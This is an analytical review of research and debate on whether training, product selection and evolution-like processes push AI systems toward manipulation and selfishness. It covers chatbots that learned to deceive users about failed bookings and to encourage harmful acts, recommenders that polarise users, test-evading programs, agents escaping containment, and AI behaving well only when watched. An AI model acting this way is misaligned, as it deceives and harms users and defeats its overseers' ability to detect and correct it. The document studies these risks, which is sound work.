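Q-learning found this kind of strategy. With left-wing users, the recommender mostly tried centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of the series, which revealed the user's leaning. It then mostly recommended right-wing articles in the second quarter and left-wing articles in the second half. With right-wing users, it did the reverse. For the centrist user, whose opinions it could not polarise, it followed the user's initial preferences. It used the same strategy on four types of user that were not in its training data.

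The manipulative strategy earned only slightly more than a simple policy that chose at random for the first third of the series and then stayed with the source that had done best. The random choices in that simple policy sometimes polarised users by chance. Repeated training still kept arriving at the manipulative strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans had deliberately used a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best available policy, even when its advantage is slight. The large neural networks in commercial recommenders are not guaranteed to converge in this way.

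*Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that the industry commonly trains recommenders to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, then displays the items with the highest predictions. It also describes a newer system that forecasts how strong a listening habit an item will create. Such a system can serve people better, because a habit may be a better sign of lasting satisfaction than a click. But it also gives the recommender credit for changing what a user does over the following months, which training on brief engagement does not.

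### Limiting the shift in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to keep long-term training without rewarding manipulation. They proposed that an operator predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it, then penalise changes that depart from those the operator has reason to consider safe.

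The study measured how far users' preferences had moved from their starting preferences and from those they would develop with a random feed, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. It did this by calculating how engaging the items a user chose would have been under each set of reference preferences. If a recommender has made users enjoy things they would otherwise have disliked, their actual engagement is high but the engagement calculated under the reference preferences is low.

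The simulated users started with similar tastes. Users with certain other tastes chose less randomly and were therefore easier to satisfy. The table gives the total score for a series of interactions, averaged over 1,000 simulated series.

| Training | Engagement | Score by starting preferences | Score by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
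| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-term training increased engagement by 31% over short-sighted training, but the chosen items had slightly negative value by either reference point. The short-sighted recommender also moved users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, though much less than the long-term one did. Short-sighted training can therefore hide an incentive to change users' tastes without preventing the change.

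The penalised recommenders were trained on the sum in the last column, so their good results on it are unsurprising. The drop in engagement is more informative. Adding the penalty to long-term training reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a commercial platform might consider it large.

Those results relied on perfect knowledge of how users change. The researchers also tried replacing that knowledge with a user model trained on 7,500 recorded series of interactions. The penalised recommender still did far better than the unpenalised one, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. But the user model estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly understated the difference between them, which could matter to an operator deciding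 whether a shift is small enough to accept.

A random feed is also a questionable standard for how tastes should develop. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar limit, capping both the total shift relative to a reference policy and the shift in any single step. It leaves the choice of reference partly to context, because culture and a person's stage of development affect which changes are appropriate.

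*MONA* (2025) returns to short-sighted training, which optimises each action only for its own reward, but it includes in that reward an overseer's judgement of whether the action is likely to be good in the long run. The system can then learn useful long-term behaviour without learning from the later results of a manipulative plan. But Krueger and colleagues' tests suggest that if an operator trains many such systems and copies those with the best long-term results, the copying could again reveal the incentive to change users.

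### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

A chatbot can profit from influencing a user within a single conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. In each round the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 as the user might. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth. They used a language model to help write roughly 128,000 opening situations across four settings.

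| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after the user took the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

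Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Real people seeking therapy would often reward difficult but useful advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a user population in which only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour almost only with them. It scored the same as before training on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. An operator who checked average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

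Two safeguards had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data improved scores on the standard tests but otherwise did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

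Short-sighted training gives little protection here, because the rating arrives within the same conversation. All the main experiments used conversations of one or two turns. Training over as many as 10 turns was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

Most of these results, however, do not show a chatbot changing its users. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot learns to endorse a wish or opinion the user already has. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming and distinguish it from deeper, lasting changes to a person's preferences. The advice setting is closest to Krueger and colleagues' concern, because the chatbot changes what an undecided user does and later gets better ratings as a result.

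### Effects built into the simulations

All these studies are open to the objection that the researchers built in the effect they found, since a competent learner will eventually polarise users if the simulation rewards it for doing so. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that shift occurs in their recommender by construction. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which long-term training would manipulate preferences, and Williams and colleagues concede that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic.

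Proponents of this view reply that the experiments test learning algorithms, not users. Krueger and colleagues kept the environment fixed and changed only the training method, so the difference in behaviour came from the method. The centrist user in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation provides a similar comparison, because the recommender stopped using the polarising strategy where it could not work. Williams and colleagues add that a chatbot can learn to target users with exploitable ratings even when they are a small minority.

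This reply succeeds for the claim about algorithms, because whether an incentive stays hidden depends on how a system is trained and selected, and short-sighted updates alone do not guarantee that it will. But the simulations cannot show how much real users change, or whether changing them improves the score enough to stand out among other ways of improving it. They also do not show that ordinary product development exerts comparable selection. Population-based training failed the game test only with a fairly large population and frequent copying, while a company may compare only a few versions a month.

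Evidence from real products supports one of this view's assumptions, that user feedback can be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained chatbots to earn more "Love" reactions and compared three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. Stronger training earned more of these reactions, but the most strongly trained version sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when polite flattery is common, so a model trained to predict those ratings favoured flattery, much as had happened with ChatGPT. The team judged such models unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only to help rank candidate answers, which is still a form of selection, though a weaker one.

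*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. At least in the short term, users tended to give favourable ratings to conversations that could disempower them. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers. The findings show that real ratings could contain a harmful incentive, but not that Claude's training revealed it.

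*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary change to a feed had lasting effects because the recommender learned from users' responses. This experiment also shows a real feedback loop, but it does not show that the recommender came to profit from changing users' tastes.

Selection may not need a large population if the score depends on what users ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two chatbots that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the new one succeeds with 70% of difficult requests and the old one with 30%. The new chatbot also writes more excellent routine drafts, which encourage users to return with something harder. For each chatbot, 90 out of 100 users make a second request. The new chatbot receives 80 difficult requests among those 90,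 while the old one receives 10. As a result, the new chatbot succeeds with 72.2% of second requests and the old one with 83.3%.

An operator who ran this as an A/B test and kept the higher scorer would keep the worse chatbot, because it had led users to ask for less. This can happen even if neither chatbot learns from its users. The operator could identify the better chatbot by giving both the same requests, or by reporting success separately for routine and difficult requests. Li also shows that the A/B test and the test on identical requests must agree if the new model's advantage on identical requests is large enough compared with the shift in what users ask and the variation in the model's performance across requests.

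## The view that selection favours whatever spreads

In Li's example of the two email chatbots, an operator who relies on an A/B test keeps the worse one. Others apply the same reasoning to AI development as a whole, where selection could spread traits that nobody wanted or noticed. Hendrycks expects these traits to include deception and resistance to human control.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price introduced in the early 1970s, splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and their copies. It contains nothing specific to biology, and Hendrycks cites it to argue that selection can act on software too. It reads

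change in z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

- z is the size of the trait in one variant, in this case its side effect, and z̄ is the average over all copies in use.
- w is a variant's copying rate, the number of copies in the next round for each copy in this one. Its average is w̄.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of the two, the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive if variants with larger side effects tend to spread faster, and negative if they tend to spread more slowly.
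- Δz is the difference between a variant's side effect and that of its own copies. E(w × Δz) is the average of w × Δz.

Suppose a platform runs equal numbers of three variants.

| Variant | Copying rate w | Side effect z | w × z | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 30% |
| B | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 33.3% |
| C | 1.1 | 3 | 3.3 | 36.7% |
| Average | 1.0 | 2 | 2.067 | |

The covariance is 2.067 − 1.0 × 2 = 0.067. If the copies are exact, Δz is 0 and the second term disappears. The average side effect therefore rises from 2 to 2.067 in one round, though nobody selected for it. If the copying rates stay the same, the average reaches 2.57 after 10 rounds and 2.84 after 20, and approaches 3 as variant C takes over.

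The side effect can spread without causing the faster copying. Perhaps the operator prefers C because it answers more quickly, and the side effect spreads only because it is part of the same version. Biologists call this hitchhiking. It stops if an engineer manages to move the faster code into a version without the side effect.

If the trait is the copying rate itself, z equals w and the covariance becomes the variance of w, which is never negative. In the example, the average copying rate rises from 1 to 1.0067. Similarly, under Fisher's fundamental theorem, which Hendrycks also cites, adaptation is faster when variants differ more. With exact copying and fixed rates, selection always raises the average copying rate if the variants differ in it. It raises the average of another trait only if variants with more of that trait tend to be copied faster.

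Developers can deliberately work against selection through the second term only if they know about the side effect. Suppose they make each new copy's side effect 0.1 smaller than its parent's. The second term is then −0.1, and the average falls from 2 to 1.967 despite the selection. To hold the average at 2, they would have to reduce the side effect by 0.067 per copy in that round.

### How fast an advantage spreads

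A variant that makes up 1% of all copies has a ratio of 1 to 99 to the rest. If it spreads 10% faster than the others, each round multiplies that ratio by 1.1, and the variant reaches half the population after ln(99)/ln(1.1) rounds, or about 48. With a 50% advantage, it takes about 11 rounds.

The rise is hard to notice at first. With the 10% advantage, the variant makes up only 9% of all copies after 24 rounds, half after 48 and 99% after 96.

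How many years selection takes depends on how often it happens. Hendrycks argues that software could go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime, because programs can copy and modify code far faster than organisms reproduce. But a generation counts towards these calculations only if some variants spread more than others during it. If a company compares versions and keeps the winner once a month, 48 rounds take four years, however fast its computers can copy files.

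The calculation also leaves out luck. A variant that begins as a single copy can die out early despite its advantage. If the number of new copies each copy leaves follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.1, the line dies out about 82% of the time, even with unlimited room to grow.

### Competition and selfish traits

Hendrycks starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may build systems that care about people, but he expects less scrupulous systems to outcompete them.

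He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. This requires no selfish intention. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the parasite's next host. The fluke has no plan, but its ancestors spread because they had this effect on ants.

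In Hendrycks's scenario, competition weakens human control gradually. A company first gives an AI system detailed instructions for an advertising campaign and checks the results. After a year of good campaigns, the company simply asks for another and drops the checks to save money. Later it gives the system a bank account and lets it hire staff. Rivals that keep slower human supervision lose business, so they either reduce it too or shrink.

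This competition could also favour systems with weaker restrictions. A company might tell its system "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". The system with the looser rule has more options and does better whenever it can break the law profitably. A system that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a company has built it into its daily operations, is also more likely to remain in use. If such systems design their successors, people lose influence over the next generation as well.

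Hendrycks cites as historical evidence the move away from programs that people could inspect. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had explicit rules and components with known functions. Developers later turned to deep learning, in which a system learns its own methods from data or play, because it was more versatile and performed better. This history supports the claim that competition can remove a safety property as a by-product of better performance. It is much weaker evidence that competition produces systems that resist control, because a system can be hard to understand and still easy to switch off.

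An obvious reply is that evolution also produces cooperation. Hendrycks considers several ways in which it does so and argues that none of them would reliably protect people:

- Reciprocity favours helping those who can return the help. People would have less and less to offer systems that were far more capable than they are.
- Kin selection favours helping relatives if the benefit to them, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the cost to the helper. AI systems are more closely related to one another than to people.
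- Group selection favours groups whose members help one another. Groups made up only of AI systems could outcompete groups that include people who no longer contribute.
- Moral reasoning would protect people only if moral truths exist and reason can discover them, if those truths are good for people, and if AI systems act on them.

Punishing selfish behaviour may not remove it either. Human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations, but people who hold back when they are likely to be caught keep the tendency and pass it on. An AI system that behaved well only during tests could survive in the same way. Hendrycks presents this as speculation. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

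### What makes AI evolvable

The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels developed the biological side of this argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. They use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people choose what to copy, from ecosystem scenarios, and they expect human control to weaken in the latter.

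Breeding, in which developers decide what counts as success, is already common in AI research. In evolutionary prompt search, for example, a program generates variations on an instruction to a language model, scores the answers and builds new variations from the best instructions. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a press account of the PNAS paper, also describes AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

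An ecosystem could develop if agents became able to deploy themselves and acquire computing resources. It could also develop around models whose parameters anyone can download, because many people would modify and redistribute them without a common standard for what to keep. The Brighter Side of News reports that self-improving systems largely remain in restricted test environments, that AI systems still depend on people for maintenance, and that the PNAS paper describes catastrophe as less likely in the breeder scenario.

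Software can evolve faster than living things because it can inherit acquired traits. If a model learns something useful after release and an operator saves its updated parameters, every later copy starts with the improvement, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles their parent gained at work. Developers can also merge models or share adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change what a model does. Müller and his co-authors compare this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other bacteria.

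The second term of the Price equation includes acquired traits. Random mutation changes copies in every direction, and most of the changes bring no benefit. Learning can push most changes in the same direction, so a trait may become common even if it does not make a variant spread faster. Such a trait can be harmful or helpful. For example, a developer who corrects a fault in a model's parameters passes the correction on to all its copies.

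Müller and his co-authors suggest that evolvable AI could be a major transition in evolution, meaning a change in how living things store and pass on information or in what counts as an individual. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight earlier transitions in almost four billion years. The comparison adds little to the argument that selection favours selfish traits, because that argument depends on what the environment rewards.

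Müller and colleagues base that part of the argument partly on digital evolution, in which researchers let small programs copy themselves with occasional errors. Tom Ray's Tierra, now more than 30 years old, had no performance measure. Its programs competed for memory and processor time, and those that copied themselves faster became more common. Some became parasites that lost their own copying code and used their neighbours' code instead. The hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, followed by cheats that took advantage of them.

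Tierra is good evidence that natural selection can produce exploitation without intelligence or a designer who wants it. But Ray supplied the first self-copying program and an environment in which only copying counted, so the result applies most directly to the ecosystem scenario and is weaker evidence about software that spreads only when customers choose it.

### Selection for escape

People usually try to control what spreads, but their control is usually imperfect. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the PNAS paper from Szathmáry's institute, warns that imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a variant escape that control. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria spread for this reason.

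A small difference in detection matters much more when control is stricter. Suppose an operator deletes 99% of the unauthorised copies of an ordinary program but only 98% of those of a slightly evasive one. The evasive copies survive at twice the rate, so the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies doubles each round, and the evasive program grows from 1% of the surviving population to half in about seven rounds. With the same one-point gap at deletion rates of 50% and 49%, that rise would take about 232 rounds.

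Stricter control also leaves fewer survivors. If each surviving program makes 20 new copies per round, an average of 0.2 copies survive when 99% are deleted, and 0.4 survive when 98% are deleted. The more evasive program becomes a larger share of the population, but the population is still dying out. A program would need at least 5% of its copies to escape deletion to maintain its numbers. Imperfect control can therefore work if no variant reaches that level before the population disappears. The eradication of smallpox shows that this can happen, though Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out that people have rarely eradicated an infectious disease despite centuries of effort.

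An experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria shows how selection can defeat a test meant to stop it. He used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and get extra processor time for solving logic problems. Ofria wanted to stop mutations from making the programs copy faster. After each mutation, Avida measured the new program's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent.

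Copying rates in the main population stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment did not supply the same inputs as the main one, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when the usual inputs were missing. They looked slow in the test, so Avida returned them to the main population, where they copied quickly. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. Some programs then evolved to perform the rewarded tasks at random, only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance and sped up afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and deleting programs that copied faster than their ancestors.

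This happened even though a person controlled the environment and set the criterion for survival, so the experiment is more relevant to the breeder scenario than Tierra is. The programs had no understanding of the test. Mutation produced many responses to it, and deletion removed the detectable ones. The experiment also involved far more rounds of copying than most companies' product comparisons. The final repair was fairly simple, and an operator can often copy it by monitoring a model in use as well as in tests.

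AI development has a further difficulty that livestock breeding mostly does not. Farmers have selected cattle for milk and meat, which do not help the animals escape. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argue that selecting AI systems for intelligence also makes them better at deceiving people and escaping control. In the Price equation's terms, controllability would then decline because it is negatively related to intelligence, which developers select for. This decline could be dangerous even without human-level intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals. But developers also select for obedience to instructions, which could offset the decline.

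### Accounts without self-copying programs

Two other accounts reach similar conclusions without assuming a program that copies itself. In the 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes training as a search through a huge number of possible ways to behave, which keeps and refines those that score well. Some of these may involve seeking influence, and an influence-seeking system that understands its situation would score well so that people give it more responsibility.

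Christiano doesn't know how often training would find an influence-seeking system. He worries because influence is useful for many goals, while the goal developers intend is a much narrower target. Inspectors could remove influence-seeking systems as long as they understood more than the systems did, but a sufficiently capable system could avoid detection. Many such systems might then stop cooperating at about the same time, for instance during a war or a natural disaster, when people could no longer rely on their usual means of control.

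If influence-seeking systems and well-meaning ones score equally well, the covariance between influence-seeking and copying during training is zero. Selection then neither favours nor removes influence-seeking, and its frequency depends on how often training produces it. Christiano's argument therefore requires a claim about which systems training is likely to produce, as well as a claim about selection. After release, the covariance could become positive if systems that acquire influence also persuade people to use them more.

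Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, applies the idea of selection to companies. In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, he imagines companies that automate their management and engineering and increasingly trade with one another. They grow faster than companies run by people. Eventually their combined production uses up resources that people need to live, such as drinking water and oxygen, though no single company or AI system set out to do this.

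Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step. He tells several versions of the story, with different kinds of work automated first, and they all end the same way. If one company's board slows down, its competitors take its customers. Suppose fully automated companies start with 1% of a market and their sales grow 10% faster per quarter than everyone else's. By the same calculation as before, they would have about half the market after 48 quarters, or 12 years. This could happen sooner if other companies imitated them.

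In this account, making each AI system do what its owner wants is not enough, because the harm comes from what the companies do together. But even if the process would continue without any one company, a rule that applies to all of them may stop it. If governments could enforce limits on water use, companies that grow by using more water would have less of an advantage. Critch's scenario depends on competition continuing despite attempts to regulate it.

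### From selection to selfishness

The Price equation shows how a harmful trait can spread without anyone choosing it. The step from there to selfish AI systems needs further premises:

- Harmful variants appear, and their copies inherit the harm.
- The harmful trait goes with faster copying even after customers, operators and governments have reacted to it.
- Selection increases the harm faster than developers repair it.
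- The advantage lasts for enough rounds to matter.
- People cannot stop the copying when they discover the harm.

It is easy to accept that harm can be inherited, because a copied model keeps its faults. How harm relates to copying is much less certain. If customers noticed the side effect in the table and the copying rates became 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C, the covariance would be −0.067, and the average side effect would fall from 2 to 1.933. The same equation covers both cases, so it can't be used to tell which one applies. Harm to people who do not choose the product is more likely to persist than harm to the buyer, because buyers have less reason to switch products over harm to others.

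Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness can hide this uncertainty. Selection favours traits that increase a system's copying, and such traits meet the first half of his definition. The second half, that the trait harms others, needs separate evidence. A chatbot that spreads because it gives correct answers meets the first half without harming others. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees with Hendrycks on this point because he thinks the effect of selection depends on who controls reproduction.

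Even where harm helps a variant spread, developers may be able to limit the harm if they measure it and can fix it quickly. The most alarming conclusions therefore depend mainly on whether people can still stop the copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry acknowledge in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that the unauthorised self-copying seen so far in AI systems is not yet a consequence of evolution, but argue that it could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing reviews of AI systems.

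For such an assessment, an operator could use the Price equation by recording each variant's copying rate and side effects, then calculating their covariance every round. A positive covariance would show that variants with more harmful side effects tended to be copied more, even if the average side effect had barely changed. The operator would still have to decide which side effects to measure, and could not count copies that other people made without reporting them.

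## The view that AI systems are bred, not left to evolve

People still decide which AI systems to copy and release. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper for the journal *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that selection therefore need not make these systems selfish. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient breeds.

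Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference does not affect whether selection occurs, but argue that it greatly affects which traits selection produces. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of selection to show that AI systems undergo it, then predicts selfishness from the effects of a narrower kind, in which nobody does the choosing.

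### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is one respect in which a process can be more or less like textbook natural selection. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because some spread faster than others but they don't mutate. Empires are another, since some outgrow others without having clearly defined offspring.

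| Dimension | Textbook case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random copying errors and recombination | Largely deliberate changes so far |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals, published research and shared code |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Choice of what to copy | Nobody makes it | Developers, customers and regulators make it |

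Blind selection builds complex traits by accumulating small improvements down a line of descent. When companies borrow features from one another, these lines mix, and Boudry and Friederich argue that this weakens selection somewhat. But borrowing can also spread a harmful feature faster, so a process that is less Darwinian in this respect is not necessarily safer.

Boudry and Friederich put most weight on foresight. Engineers can direct evolution by choosing which changes to try and which results to keep, and they consider the second choice more important. Even if a program generates changes at random, the people who judge the results decide which changes are kept.

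### Domestication as control over reproduction

Biologists commonly call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed on their own are called feral.

Breeders can select for docility because they control which animals reproduce. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or at least stop them from breeding, so aggressive dogs have fewer offspring. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat AI systems similarly, weeding out those that show signs of deceit or a drive for dominance. They point out that GPT-5 came from its developers' decisions about what to build next, not from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models.

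They also reject a loose use of the word "selfish". Breeders' taste for cute dogs explains why the genes of cocker spaniels spread, so there is no need to describe the genes as manipulating breeders into copying them by making the dogs cute. Likewise, a chatbot may spread because customers like it, which gives no reason to expect it to seek power.

Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication does not guarantee safety. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill while controlling every copy.

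In their April 2026 PNAS paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that this argument assumes central control, whereas many people with different aims shape which downloadable models spread. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is still breeding. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without central direction, often through decisions they did not think of as breeding. He adds that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all systems will acquire the same bad trait. This is plausible when breeders want different things, but less so when they share an aim, as do the many consumer platforms that want people to use their products more.

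Boudry responds to the objection that selecting for intelligence weakens control by arguing that developers have made chess computers more capable for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. Its record is weak evidence about an agent that can write code and rent servers, which has far more ways to interfere with the people supervising it.

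### Safety as a selling point

Competition might still push companies to breed systems that none of them would have chosen. Boudry and Friederich test this worry against two older technologies. Airlines have competed for decades, and flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards, and an accident can ruin a company. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would make nuclear power less safe, but Boudry and Friederich cite evidence that it became one of the safest sources per unit of energy.

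These cases refute the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous. They are weaker evidence about AI, partly for reasons that Boudry and Friederich themselves give. Regulators of nuclear reactors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI system can fail in many ways. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than they understand neural networks. Plane crashes are also visible, and investigators can usually trace their causes, whereas customers might not notice if a chatbot gradually made them more dependent on it, and the company would then have less to fear from them.

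Boudry and Friederich reply that opacity is nothing new. Farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance worked. This sometimes went wrong, and their example is potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. They conclude that opacity makes AI harder to control but does not make the selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

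### What training selects

The engineer Eric Drexler reaches a similar conclusion from how developers build AI systems. *The Resource Frame*, published by AI Prospects and revised in January 2026, argues that biological evolution tests whole organisms, which must survive to reproduce, so every inherited ability developed in creatures that had to keep themselves alive. Machine learning instead selects parameters that reduce error, architectures that learn efficiently, and training procedures and data that reliably give useful results. A model doesn't have to preserve itself to be selected, because developers can store, copy or rebuild it.

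An organism that dies young adds nothing to the next generation, but a model that performs badly halfway through training still supplies the error measurements used for its next update. Many products also have no single system that could preserve itself, since they combine dozens of models that start when needed and stop when the task is done.

This is a good reason not to assume that training produces a survival instinct, but it does not rule out selection among whole products. A company that runs an A/B test keeps or drops a complete version, including its model, prompt and design. A version that customers find hard to give up will stay in use longer. Drexler accepts that developers select systems for how useful and pleasing people find them, and compares this to breeding domestic animals. He also says that language models can imitate the ambition and self-preservation in the human writing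 they learn from. Such behaviour doesn't require evolution, and he expects developers to find it easier to change than an evolved drive.

### The exchange in PNAS

The argument from domestication depends on human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become selfish and resist being switched off if they copied themselves unsupervised and competed for computing power or money. They also accept that human error or a malicious actor could release such systems. But they think highly intelligent systems might even then plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. This would make the process less Darwinian, but it would not protect people from systems whose plans conflicted with human plans.

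Boudry returned to the subject in a 2026 PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, where he called the April paper's estimate of how close this danger is "overstated". Müller and colleagues replied in July that breeders of complex AI systems can only judge outward behaviour, which biologists call the phenotype. Tests of behaviour are poor at finding rare but catastrophic failures. For instance, a model that fails catastrophically once in a million uses has about a 99% chance of passing 10,000 random tests.

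Müller and his co-authors also invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want governments to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that breeders will probably see only outward behaviour, but says the same was true of all breeding until recently. He rejects the precautionary principle because it counts the risks of a new technology but not the harm of going without it. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. But he allows that a narrower principle may be reasonable for truly catastrophic and irreversible risks.

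The reply about outward behaviour is only partly convincing. Dog breeders managed without genetics because dogs rarely behave well only when a breeder is watching. But in Ofria's experiment, programs evolved that copied themselves slowly in the test environment and quickly outside it. Boudry cites newer models' better scores on alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend, as evidence of successful domestication. These tests also measure outward behaviour, so they cannot show whether models behave equally well elsewhere.

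The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry and Friederich argue that a system would hide its selfishness from breeders only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness first evolved. But Ofria's programs avoided detection without any motive. It is harder to meet Boudry and Friederich's other requirement for deception to evolve, that deceptive systems outcompete honest ones over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them.

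Boudry goes further and says that a language model's future spread does not depend at all on whether it deceives anyone once it is in use. This is true of a fixed model that nobody retrains or compares with others, but false when an operator trains the next version on users' ratings, as Williams and colleagues showed with a booking chatbot.

The two sides differ less on policy than the tone of their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the PNAS researchers want to go further and put all reproduction of AI systems under complete, centralised human control. Such control would be hard to reconcile with models that anyone can download.

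Boudry expects any feral AI to lead to an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and expects domesticated AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. Their help depends on whether they are roughly as capable as the feral systems and stay under control.

Readers who commented on his essay raised a 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A breakout like this is a failure of human control, but it would be evidence of feral evolution only if the agents had also left copies that inherited their traits and spread without supervision.

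### Measuring evolvability

Rana and Singh propose assessing evolvability by checking a model, together with its tools, memory and access to other systems, for five properties. The table applies this check to two invented products.

| Property | Chatbot that staff test and release | Agent that rents servers to run copies |
|---|---|---|
| Starts new copies on its own | No | Yes |
| Passes on changes to prompts, memory, tools or parameters | Yes, if staff keep them | Yes |
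| Has a source of variation | Staff edit and retrain it | It rewrites its own instructions |
| Faces selection pressure | Engagement and sales | Income and avoiding deletion |
| Can act on its surroundings | Only through conversation | Through a browser, code and cloud accounts |

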